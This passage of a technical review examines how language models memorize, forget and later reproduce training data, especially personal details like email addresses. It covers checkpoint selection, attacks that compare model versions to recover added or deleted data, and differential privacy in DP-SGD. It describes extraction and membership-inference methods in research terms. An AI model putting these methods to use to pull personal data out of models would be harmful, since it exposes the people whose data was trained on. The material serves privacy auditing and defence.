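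A typical item of personal data combines both types. A phone number is a random string, but the name and the sentence around it are natural text. As with a canary, the model cannot learn to predict the digits from any other text. The name may occur on many later pages, and it is unclear whether those pages help to preserve its link to the number or overwrite it. None of these experiments followed such details through the training of a large model. Memory of them probably also declines quickly at first and then slowly, since this pattern appears in so many different settings, but the number of tokens this takes could differ greatly from one detail to another.

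## How forgotten data comes back

A model may reproduce a sensitive sequence that it could not reproduce at an earlier checkpoint. This seems to have been common in OLMo 7B, where Leybzon and Kervadec counted thousands of sequences that became reproducible from one checkpoint to the next. The model had trained on only about 1% of its data between checkpoints, so most of these sequences can't have come from documents it had just seen for the first time.

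Privacy tests usually cover one version of a model. A test that finds little private data protects people only as long as the result holds after further training.

### Reappearance during ordinary training

*Latent memorization* means that a model does not output a sequence at one checkpoint but does at a later one, although the sequence has not occurred again in the training data. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two open models with public checkpoints and a known data order. They chose sequences that occurred once, early in training, and that a standard compression program could shrink by less than a fifth. Repetitive text compresses well, and they expected private information to be both rare and hard to compress.

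Each checkpoint received 32 tokens of a sequence as a prompt and generated the next 64 with greedy decoding. The score is the edit distance between the generated text and the original, which is the smallest number of tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. A perfect copy scores 0, a copy with one wrong token scores 1, and unrelated text scores close to 64.

The Pythia checkpoints covered steps 10,000 to 43,000 at intervals of 3,000 steps. The average edit distance showed no clear trend, and scores improved about as often as they got worse. Their spread did not grow either, as it would have if each score had kept drifting away from its starting point. The model had not memorized most of the sequences at all, but the edit distance for some fell from above 50 at step 10,000 to below 10 within the next 10,000 steps. Amber's scores also fluctuated without a trend.

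Duan and colleagues suspected that the model still held these sequences at step 10,000, and that later training acts on a stored sequence much like random noise, sometimes hiding it and sometimes revealing it. To test this, they made 200 copies of the step-10,000 checkpoint, added a small random number to each of every copy's weights, and kept the best output for each sequence. The scores improved to about the level of the step-19,000 checkpoint. This did not bring out sequences the model had never memorized or text it had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 samples from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the latent sequences at any of the four levels of randomness the researchers tried.

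Picking the best of 200 outputs requires knowing the true text, so this method suits an auditor better than an outsider. Still, it shows that an extraction test can fail on one set of weights and succeed on another that is almost identical.

### Why steady decay can look like fluctuation

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which the trace of a passage shrank steadily after the passage last appeared, partly because Duan and colleagues started measuring late. If the sequences were spread evenly over the first 10,000 steps, the average one was already 5,000 steps old at the first measurement. According to the line that Chang and colleagues fitted for OLMo 7B, the model keeps less than a fifth of its peak gain on a passage after that many updates, so the fastest forgetting would already have been over. The measurements also ended at step 43,000 of about 143,000, so they can't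 establish Duan and colleagues' conclusion that the model keeps such sequences for the rest of training.

The flat average is also weak evidence about the sequences the model had memorized. The model had not memorized most of the sequences, so it could not forget them, and their scores varied more or less at random. The researchers rescaled each sequence's scores to the same spread before averaging, which gave this random variation as much weight as real forgetting.

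Greedy output can also change abruptly while the log-likelihood changes slowly. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.41 and a wrong one has 0.40. A tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. The model then continues from the wrong token, so one error near the start can make most of the 64 tokens wrong. Another tiny change can reverse the order again and bring back the whole passage. The latent sequences had much lower loss than sequences the model never memorized, which is consistent with this explanation. A likelihood test might have detected them when the extraction test did not.

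### Sequences that only seem to occur once

A more serious doubt is whether the reappearing sequences occurred only once. Both models trained on deduplicated data, and Duan and colleagues counted a sequence as repeated if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with other training text. This rule can miss text that repeats with small changes. One of their published examples is a blog's disclaimer that tells readers to verify product claims with the manufacturer. The wording looks like stock text, but the blog's name interrupts it after about 26 tokens, so copies on other blogs could go uncounted. Another example is an automatic reply in a chat channel for Ubuntu users, where only the username changes. The model could have become better at predicting both sequences by training on similar text from other blogs and chats.

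Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found many cases like these. They sorted the sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized by how often each occurred, and examined the rarest 6% by hand:

| Type of text | Share of the rare cases |
|---|---|
| Templates, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
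| Patterns that continue themselves, such as numbered lists | 17% |
| Combinations of frequent phrases | 8% |

Either the search had missed copies of these texts, or the model could produce them without memorizing them. In the second case, a checkpoint from before the text appeared in training could already produce it.

Huang and colleagues also tested single occurrences directly, by inserting recent web texts once each into the continued training of Pythia models. At its peak, the 6.9B model could reproduce about 12 tokens of a text, or about 5 if the text's tokens had been shuffled. The 12-token result used batches of 128 sequences. Larger batches reduced the number considerably, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. It would therefore be surprising if the much smaller Pythia 1B had memorized 64 tokens of unfamiliar text after one occurrence.

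Some forgotten data may reappear because the model has improved in general. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) examined checkpoints of Pythia 12B and found that the number of memorized sequences kept growing during training, while heavily duplicated text made up a shrinking share of them. Repetition alone therefore could not explain the growth. The researchers conjecture that the model had become better at completing complicated templates.

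The comparison with unseen text in the noise experiment does not rule out that sequences seem to reappear only because the model has improved. Duan and colleagues selected the latent sequences because the model's output for them had improved sharply between checkpoints, but they did not select the unseen texts that way. A better control would apply the same rule to text the model had not yet trained on. The share of sequences that passed would show how often this happens.

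Some evidence does suggest that memorized data stays stored in the model. Eichin and colleagues identified a small set of weights that influenced memorization early in Pythia's pretraining. Intervening on these weights suppressed memorized text in the final model, so it still depended on them.

There is good evidence that a model can stop outputting a text and later output it again without seeing another exact copy. The evidence is much weaker for complex private details that truly occurred only once. Even when a text returns because the model has improved at prediction in general, this can expose private data if the model also holds a weak trace of the private part. Huang and colleagues found that only some tokens of a memorized passage depend on the particular prompt that triggers it, while the model fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. A model that has stored a phone number may fail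 to output it because it gets the preceding sentence wrong, then output it once it predicts that sentence correctly.

### Recovery when documents repeat in a fixed order

A fine-tuning experiment gives cleaner evidence that training on other text can restore a memory. *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia 1B on the openings of 100 news articles that were not in its pretraining corpus. Training made ten updates on each article before moving to the next, and went through the series five times in the same order.

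The loss on the first article rose as the model trained on the others, as one would expect. In the second pass, however, it peaked at about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had regained more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. The researchers measure this as

recovery score = (highest loss − loss just before the repeat) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous occurrence)

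Suppose the loss on an article is 2.0 just after the model trains on it, rises to 3.0, and then falls to 2.4 before the model trains on the article again. The loss rose by 1.0 and fell by 0.6, so the score is 60%. Because the score is calculated from the loss, it can't come from a switch between two almost equally probable tokens.

When Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles in each pass, the loss on an article kept rising until the model saw it again. Recovery under a fixed order seems to happen because articles close together in that order come to have similar representations in the model, so training on one also helps with its neighbours. This recovery was weak in a model with 160 million parameters and much stronger from 410 million upwards.

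Pretraining normally shuffles the data and makes one update per batch, so this kind of recovery is unlikely to matter there. It could matter when a developer repeatedly trains a model on a small collection in a fixed order, such as customer records sorted by date. A test for memorization of a record would then detect less in the middle of a pass than just before the record's next turn.

### Similar details in later data

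Training a model on one person's details can also make it reveal another person's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. Each address appeared only once in the dataset. For each test, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from web pages and searched its output for the addresses. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced none of them in this test.

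The model produced many addresses only at a later checkpoint, not at the first one after it had trained on them. Borkar and colleagues call this *assisted memorization* and attribute up to a third of the memorization in their experiments to it. They also found it in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, but it was less prominent in smaller versions of GPT-2. The model also resumed producing some addresses that it had stopped producing.

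Whether the addresses became extractable depended partly on which data came later in training, not just on time. To test this, the researchers went back to the point where the model first trained on an address and repeated the following stretch with different data. They did this seven times for each of four addresses. The addresses became extractable in 10 of the 28 trials (35.7%), so no single set of texts was necessary.

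Overlap between an address and the recent training data mattered most. For each of the 177 late-emerging addresses, the researchers searched the latest stretch of data for addresses built from the same names. They removed the passages containing these similar addresses and trained again from the previous checkpoint. Only 10 of the 177 addresses then emerged. A simple classifier could also predict which of several addresses with the same first name would emerge. Its most useful input was the number of pairs of neighbouring tokens an address shared with the most recent training data.

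The removal experiment may exaggerate the effect of other people's details. Some of the runs seem to have made three passes over the data, so an address could have appeared again shortly before it emerged. A filter that matches the names in an address would then have removed that address as well as other people's details. The repeated trials avoid this problem because they used only data the model had not yet seen, but they cover just four addresses.

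*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support. It found that, among sequences a model had learned at a similar speed, the memorized ones usually shared more eight-token strings with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. In the Enron emails, however, the sequences that Pythia 1.4B had not memorized had more overlap. With 32-token strings, the emails followed the usual pattern, so the length of the shared text may matter too.

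### Adding and removing other people's data

Borkar and colleagues also measured how adding people to a dataset affects those already in it. They fine-tuned ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on the same addresses plus another 10%, and so on. Using random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Addresses from the original 10% leaked up to about 7.5 times as often when the other 90% were also in the data.

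The models may not have memorized the original addresses any better. The test used prompts unrelated to the people concerned, and a model trained on more email addresses probably writes more of them in response to any prompt, which gives every memorized address more chances to appear. If so, the people affected are no better off, but a test with a more specific prompt might show a smaller increase.

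Removing some addresses from the training data also made models leak others. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. The new model leaked addresses that the previous one had not. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts extracted no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Random variation between training runs doesn't fully explain these leaks, because models retrained on the unchanged data leaked fewer addresses than models retrained after a deletion.

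The newly exposed addresses had been about as predictable under the first model as the ones it leaked, so they were probably close to leaking from the start. Each round produced a separate model, so no model had forgotten these addresses and then recovered them. A person whose address did not leak in the first test could still find it in the next version's output because someone else had asked to have their own data deleted.

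### Fine-tuning a finished model

Borkar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also bring out personal details from pretraining. Their experiment does not test this, because the addresses and the text that brought them out belonged to the same fine-tuning run.

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested more directly whether later fine-tuning restores earlier memories. It used 100 pairs of names and email addresses that the models had learned before a period of unrelated training. GPT-2 Medium could still give 42 of the addresses afterwards, and fine-tuning raised this to 63. A matched checkpoint that had never trained on the pairs gave 13 correct addresses both before and after the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the gain. Across six models, the gains ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points.

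The researchers taught the models the pairs in a controlled training stage, separate from the models' original pretraining. A detail that occurs once among trillions of tokens may leave a much weaker trace, so these percentages don't estimate how much fine-tuning would recover from a real corpus.

The addresses were also easier to reconstruct than most private data because the researchers had derived each name from its address. Recovery was much weaker when they paired names with random strings instead. A model that first gave 95% of the strings correctly gave 1% after unrelated training and only 2% after fine-tuning. With addresses from outside Enron's own domain, average recovery barely changed, from 46.0% to 46.7%. Phone numbers may be harder to recover than these addresses because they are more like random strings.

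Fine-tuning also recovered almost nothing from two models that Li and colleagues had trained to suppress the pairs. But one of these models still gave 71 of the 100 addresses without further fine-tuning, and the other gave 32. A model can therefore resist this kind of recovery and still leak a lot. Huang and colleagues found that methods for making a model unlearn a text often failed to remove it and also made the model worse.

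*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning chat models made the extractable share of books' text 2.5 to more than 15 times as large.

### What ordinary post-training leaves behind

Developers usually put a model through several stages of post-training before releasing it as a chatbot. Banaei and colleagues tested whether this removes the trace of a document that appeared once in mid-training. They ran both their OLMo 2 1B model and its twin through AI2's full post-training recipe, using the same data in the same order. The table shows the results after each stage, measured on the original documents.

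| Last stage completed | Average gain (nats per token) | Share of the mid-training gain | AUC | Documents detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Training on example answers | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 | 4.7% |

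After post-training, 89% of the average gain remained. The gain grew from 70% to 90% of its original size during preference training, although the documents did not appear again. But the variation between documents also grew and the AUC kept falling, so an auditor who looked only at the average gain would conclude that the memory was returning when the AUC indicated further fading.

Post-training also changed which documents showed the largest gain. The correlation between the gain in each pair before and after post-training was only 0.32. Noise in the scores probably explains some of this, but the changes also differed by type of text. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts and rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, for full arXiv papers. Tests on the model before post-training therefore give a good estimate of the average trace in the released chatbot, but they are poor at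 predicting which documents are easiest to detect.

### What "forgotten" can mean

A developer can reasonably call a sequence forgotten if a specified test no longer succeeds on a specified checkpoint. But the sequence may still influence the weights, and the same test may succeed again after more training. Jagielski and colleagues define forgetting by a limit on an attack's success. To protect people over a model's lifetime, that limit would have to hold at every later step too.

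A model may reproduce a forgotten sequence from only a weak trace, completing the text with names, formats and phrases it learned elsewhere. The sequence's return therefore does not prove that the model had kept an intact copy, and Li and colleagues do not claim that individual memories remained unchanged inside their models. To show that any trace remained, researchers need to compare the model with one that never trained on the sequence, as Li and colleagues did.

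A claim that a model has forgotten data has to remain true after any later training the model might receive, and the range of possible training depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on any data, and the developer can't test every result in advance. A developer who keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model can test each new version before release. Borkar and colleagues recommend that these tests cover data from the model's whole training history, since the latest stage may lead the model to output details from an earlier one. Measuring log-likelihood as well as output would help, because the latent sequences in Pythia already had an unusually low loss at a checkpoint that did not reproduce them.

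## Choosing a checkpoint

Checkpoints from the same training run leak different amounts of private data, so a developer could save many of them, run the same leakage tests on each, and release the one that leaks least among those of acceptable quality. Most of the extra work is in the tests, because developers save checkpoints anyway and the training itself stays the same.

### What the choice can achieve

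Choosing an earlier checkpoint has the clearest benefit when the developer knows where the sensitive data is in the training order. Suppose a stolen customer database is found in the batches from update 600,000 onwards. A checkpoint from before that update can't have memorized the database, unless copies of it appeared earlier. The developer can release that checkpoint or resume training from it on cleaned data.

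A checkpoint from much later in training also helps, because the trace of the sensitive data has had time to fade, as it did in the twin experiment. The worst choice is a checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that data.

Shuffling scatters most private data throughout the corpus, so every checkpoint is saved soon after the model has trained on some people's pages. Switching to another checkpoint therefore mostly changes whose details the model was trained on most recently.

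The total amount of memorized text also varies between checkpoints. Leybzon and Kervadec found the least memorization midway through training, so a developer could release a checkpoint from that stage. That model will usually be noticeably worse than the finished one, because it has had only half its training and its learning rate has not yet fallen. Stopping as soon as the model starts to overfit does not avoid memorization either. *Memorization Without Overfitting* reports that larger models memorize more of their data before overfitting begins.

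Stopping training early can reduce memorization but still leave more private data extractable than another method would at the same loss. *Cheap Forgetting* tested this by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on text that contained 100 planted 16-digit numbers. The researchers extracted 97% of the numbers from the fine-tuned model and 71% from an earlier checkpoint of the same run, which had a loss of about 2.25 on new text. They then mixed the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model. They extracted only 7% from a mix with the same loss as the earlier checkpoint, and none from an equal mix. Mixing works because the original model never trained on the numbers. In pretraining, a developer usually has no good model trained without the private data to mix in.

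Tests on intermediate checkpoints can also warn developers of a problem while they can still change the remaining data. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* found that Pythia's intermediate checkpoints predicted a model's memorization better than smaller, fully trained models did.

### Why the lowest reading is too low

Choosing the lowest of many test results makes the chosen model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, and each would reproduce exactly 1% of the sensitive sequences in the corpus. The developer tests each checkpoint on its own random sample of 1,000 sequences. A test finds ten on average, with a standard deviation of about three (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1). The probability that a given test finds five or fewer is about 6.6%, so the probability that at least one of the 20 does is

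1 − (1 − 0.066)²⁰ ≈ 0.75

The lowest count averages 4.6, so the developer would typically report an extraction rate between 0.4% and 0.5%. That is less than half the true rate, and the checkpoint is no safer than the other 19.

An ordinary confidence limit doesn't correct this. A 95% upper limit should fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. In this example, the limit is too low whenever a test finds four sequences or fewer, and the lowest of the 20 counts is in that range 44% of the time.

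If the checkpoints' true rates differ, part of the apparent advantage is real, though possibly a small part. Suppose the true rates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.31 points, so only about 9% of the variance in the measured rates reflects real differences (0.1² / (0.1² + 0.31²)). A checkpoint measured at 0.5% would then have a true rate of about 0.95% on average.

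Testing every checkpoint on the same 1,000 sequences reduces the error, because an unusually easy sample lowers every checkpoint's reading. Some error remains because checkpoints differ in which sequences they reproduce, as OLMo 7B's did. The developer will therefore tend to pick a checkpoint that happens to fail to reproduce the sampled sequences.

### What a fresh test set corrects

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one sample and measure its leakage with a separate sample. In the example, the second measurement would correctly average 1%. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) instead chose each checkpoint by its performance on ordinary tasks and measured leakage only afterwards. This avoids the selection bias but does not select for lower leakage.

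A fresh sample works only once, because if the developer keeps testing checkpoints on it until one passes, it becomes part of the selection too. It also corrects the measured rate without helping the developer choose a better checkpoint. To distinguish a true rate of 0.8% from one of 1% with 80% reliability, the developer would need about 35,000 sequences per checkpoint.

A weak test will miss the same kinds of memorization however large the sample is. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a membership test based on the tokens a model predicts wrongly. On fine-tuned models, it found up to nine times as many training texts as earlier tests at low false-positive rates. A checkpoint that looked safe under an older test might do badly under this one.

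Which checkpoint is safer can also depend on the test. Suppose that on a 50-token passage, checkpoint A gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining one 0.3 and a wrong token a higher probability. Checkpoint B gives every correct token 0.9.

| Test | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Fails | Reproduces the passage |
| Chance that one sampled continuation matches | 18% | 0.5% |
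| Log-likelihood (nats per token) | −0.03 | −0.11 |

A developer who uses greedy decoding would choose checkpoint A, although a user who samples from that checkpoint is about 36 times as likely to get the passage.

An average extraction rate also does not show whose data is at risk. *Leak It* (2026) found that extraction from Pythia and OLMo models was very uneven across documents, concentrated in code but also present in prose. The checkpoint with the lowest overall rate might reproduce less code but more personal text. The paper recommends reporting extraction for individual documents, broken down by type of text, instead of a single AUC. Choosing by a membership score has a similar weakness, since Noor and colleagues found that strong scores do not necessarily identify the individual email addresses and phone numbers that a model will output.

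### Averaged models

Developers often release an average of several models' weights instead of a single checkpoint. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that the averaged versions of OLMo 2 13B often leaked more training text than any of the models averaged, although their loss suggested less overfitting. A developer who tested only the individual models, or who relied on loss, would have underestimated the leakage.

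One possible explanation is that the models share much of their training text but differ randomly because they saw it in a different order. Each may get a different token of a memorized passage wrong, and averaging may remove these errors. This would fit the results of Duan and colleagues, who recovered some hidden sequences by making small random changes to a model's weights. It would also explain why averaging helped in *Cheap Forgetting*, where one of the two models had never trained on the secrets.

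Averaging checkpoints doesn't improve a formal privacy guarantee either. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) considers checkpoints from a single run of differentially private training. Under the standard analysis, their average has no better guarantee than the least private checkpoint in it, which is usually the latest. The privacy loss already includes every training step up to that checkpoint, and averaging can't reduce it. Developers therefore have to test the exact weights they will release.

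### Why several checkpoints reveal more than one

The choice of checkpoint protects people less if the developer also publishes the rejected ones. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured what an attacker gains from having several checkpoints. The study took 100,000 sequences from the first 100,000 training steps of Pythia and tested only later checkpoints, so every checkpoint had already trained on every sequence. Pooling the output of these checkpoints raised the extraction rate by a factor of more than 1.5.

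In a separate test on 2,000 pieces of personal information, the best single model produced 22.2% of them and the pooled checkpoints 33.1%. Some of this increase probably comes from lucky guesses, since more checkpoints mean more attempts, and the test had no matched controls to account for them. Deduplicating the training data reduced how much ordinary text could be extracted, but an attacker with several checkpoints still recovered more than an attacker with one.

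Comparing checkpoints can reveal more than pooling their output. What two versions have in common largely cancels out, and the difference reflects the data that the model trained on in between. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain this with averages. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 999 employees, which is $50,000. One person joins, and the new average is $50,070. Neither figure reveals anyone's salary, but together they give the newcomer's exactly:

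1,000 × 50,070 − 999 × 50,000 = $120,000

The researchers found a similar effect in classifiers. On a set of clothing images, a membership test was right 52% of the time when it used a single model and 79% of the time when it also used updated versions. The risk was higher when the new data differed sharply from the old.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, had already shown that this works for text. They score a phrase by how much the probabilities of its words rose between the old version and the new one:

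score = Σ [p_new(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − p_old(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

Searching for the highest-scoring phrases requires no knowledge of the new data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on Reddit comments, then trained it again with newsgroup messages about the Middle East added. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. A search starting with the word "Turkey" ranked the phrase second. An equivalent search using only the new network did not rank it in the top 10,000. The researchers had stopped training each network once it no longer improved on separate text, so early stopping did not prevent the leak.

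The same comparison can expose deleted data. If a developer removes someone's messages, retrains the model and releases it, anyone who kept the old version can search for phrases that became less probable in the new one. The deletion may therefore leave the person who requested it more exposed than before.

More training between the two versions weakens the signal. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted a five-word phrase in an update, and the phrase scored 3.27 out of 5. The score fell to 0.26 when they trained the model on more text before comparing it with the old version. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the planted phrase made up a much larger share of the data than a single web page does in pretraining.

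In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, comparing model versions helped only a little with single documents. Subtracting a document's log-likelihood under the public checkpoint saved before mid-training raised the AUC from 0.519 to 0.603. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of ten documents, the AUC reached 0.771.

Many of the traces had faded by the end of mid-training, so comparing two neighbouring checkpoints might reveal more about a document the model trained on between them. But an outsider would not have the twin model and would have to separate the document's gain from the model's general changes between the checkpoints.

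An early checkpoint can also serve as a baseline for tests on the final model. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, tested image classifiers by comparing the final model's score on an image with an early checkpoint's scores on similar images. The early checkpoint had not yet memorized particular images, so its scores were a better estimate of how a model would score an image it had never trained on. They recommend the method mainly for internal audits, because outsiders rarely have early checkpoints. Pythia and OLMo 2 are exceptions, since anyone can download their early checkpoints.

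A developer who wants to limit these attacks has to keep the other checkpoints private. This would hurt research, since much of the evidence about forgetting comes from published checkpoints.

### The choice can itself reveal private data

Suppose a developer searches every checkpoint for one woman's phone number and releases the latest checkpoint that does not output it. The developer will almost certainly release the last of 20 checkpoints if her number is not in the corpus, but may release the seventeenth if it is. Anyone who knows the rule and sees which checkpoint was released therefore learns something about whether her number is in the corpus, even if they could learn nothing from the weights.

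Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give a small example of such a leak. They trained a classifier on 40 artificial points and tuned one setting for the highest accuracy. Adding eight outliers changed the best value, so someone who saw that value could infer whether the outliers were in the data. They constructed this case to make the leak visible, and a single setting can reveal only a little. But the settings they discuss include when to stop training, which a developer decides by choosing a checkpoint.

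In the strict form of differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The guarantee has to cover the choice of checkpoint as well as the training. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) shows that if each of K candidates has a guarantee of ε, the guarantee for releasing the best one can be as weak as Kε.

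To see why, suppose a training run has a 10% chance of producing a poor model if someone's data is included and a 16.5% chance if it is not. These differ by a factor of e^0.5, so ε is 0.5. The best of 20 independent runs is poor only if all 20 are, and the probability of that differs by a factor of (e^0.5)²⁰ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The chance that all 20 are poor is tiny in both cases, but the strict guarantee has to hold even for outcomes this rare.

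Making the number of runs random avoids most of this privacy loss. A poor result may then just mean that the developer did only one run, so it reveals much less about the data. Liu and Talwar reduce the total privacy loss to 3ε this way, or to 2ε if the developer sets a target score in advance and stops at the first candidate that reaches it. Papernot and Steinke achieve 2ε without a target by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) allows candidates with different privacy guarantees, and the total ε is roughly twice that of the chosen candidate. For example, if the candidates have an ε of 1 and 8, choosing the more private one gives a total of about 2.

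These methods cannot give the original proposal a privacy guarantee, because they require every candidate to be differentially private already. Checkpoints from ordinary training have no such guarantee, and choosing the one that leaks least does not provide it.

If the developer does train with differential privacy, the standard analysis covers all the checkpoints of a run together, so the developer can choose among them by their quality on held-out text without weakening the guarantee for the training data. Scoring them on the training data itself would weaken it. This is a problem for leakage tests, which usually check whether a model reproduces its training data. Canaries offer a way around the problem because they contain nobody's private data.

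Researchers can at least record which choices they made after looking at private data, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) does in detail. One of its comparison runs stopped when it reached a preset limit on private data. The researchers then raised the limit from 5 to 10 and resumed the run, and they disclose that its result depends on a choice made with access to that data. Without such a record, readers can't tell whether a published ε also covers the choice of checkpoint.

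## Whether data order can give a provable guarantee

A provable privacy guarantee has to hold even against someone who examines the weights directly and knows all the other training data. Tests on the finished Hubble model detected no memorization of text from the first quarter of training, but this doesn't prove that placing private data early would protect it from such a person.

### What differential privacy promises

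Differential privacy compares training on two datasets, S and S′, that differ in one record, such as one document. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from random choices during training, such as the noise the algorithm adds. The δ is a small allowance for failure, and setting it to zero gives the strict form of the definition.

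This limits every membership test. Let O be the set of models for which a test concludes that a document was in the training data. If the test reaches that conclusion for 1% of models trained without the document, it can do so for at most e^ε × 1% + δ of models trained with it. For ε = 1 and negligible δ, that limit is about 2.7%. For ε = 5 it is above 100%, so it does not restrict the test at this false-positive rate.

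Differential privacy also limits extraction, but how much it helps depends on how easy the secret was to guess without the model. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives the exact relationship. Under the strict form of differential privacy, access to the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by at most e^ε, which is about 3,000 when ε is 8. If the secret is a random ten-digit phone number, an attacker with 1,000 guesses would succeed with a probability of one in ten million without the model, and at most 0.03% with it. If the attacker already knows all but the last four digits, a single guess with access to the model could succeed up to 30% of the time.

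The guarantee applies to one record, so if the same number appears in eight documents, each with ε = 1, the guarantee for that number can be as weak as ε = 8.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee. Each update has four parts:

1. **Sample.** The program picks a random batch, usually by including each record independently with a small probability.
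2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. **Update.** It divides the result by the batch size and moves the weights against it, scaled by the learning rate.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, write the whole step as

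θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / |Bₜ|) × (Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; x), C) + Zₜ)

where the sum runs over the records x in batch Bₜ, ℓ is the loss and Zₜ is the noise. Suppose C is 1 and a page with a leaked password has a gradient of length 5. Clipping reduces it to length 1, so adding or removing the page changes the sum by at most 1 in total. With σ = 1, the noise in every coordinate is typically as large as that. The argument does not depend on the loss function, because clipping enforces the limit whatever gradient the page produces.

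The privacy loss of a training run grows with the number of steps that might use a record. The standard calculation combines the losses from these steps as if the developer released every checkpoint. Random sampling reduces the calculated loss, because an attacker who doesn't know which steps used a record learns less from each one.

Under the standard calculation, a record doesn't get a stronger privacy guarantee for appearing early in training. Later steps that don't use the record can't weaken its guarantee, but the calculation leaves out any protection they might add. In a single pass with the same noise at every step, the first and last records get the same ε.

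### Replaying ordinary training

Ordinary training adds no noise. If the data order and starting weights are fixed, training on S always produces the same model, and training on S′ almost always produces a different one. Let O contain only the model trained on S. Its probability is 1 under S and 0 under S′, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ. For any finite ε, this holds only if δ is 1, which would allow complete failure.

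An attacker who knows the rest of the data and the order can exploit this by repeating the training with and without the record, then checking which result matches the released weights. Jagielski and colleagues tried this attack on logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on images of clothing in a fixed order. For images that the model saw in the fifth pass, the attack was still 97% accurate after 95 further passes. They attribute the errors to small, unpredictable rounding differences on graphics processors. The caption of their plot instead describes a neural network, 45 further passes and perfect accuracy. For an attacker without this knowledge of the data and order, the images became steadily harder to detect.

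They also prove the point for a program that estimates an average. Each step moves the estimate θ a little towards the next data point x:

θ ← (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

If two runs differ in one data point, every later step multiplies the gap between their estimates by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.01, the gap after 1,000 steps is about 1.7 billionths of its original size. The gap never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so the attacker can always tell the runs apart.

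A secret order makes a replay much harder, but it does not give a finite ε. Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such an attacker could train on every possible order, with and without the record, and the two sets of models would generally not overlap.

Replaying the pretraining of a large model would cost about as much as the original run, and the attacker would need almost all of its data. This is conceivable for a fully open model. Suppose a developer publishes its corpus, data order and code after deleting one person's page from the published copy. Someone who has the page from another source could put it back and repeat the training. Rounding differences would make the replay inexact, but they aren't designed to hide a page, and a guarantee needs noise of a known size.

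### Amplification by iteration

One theorem does reward early position, but it requires noise. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, consider a single pass over n records in a fixed order, one record per step. At each step the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the gradient. The theorem needs these conditions:

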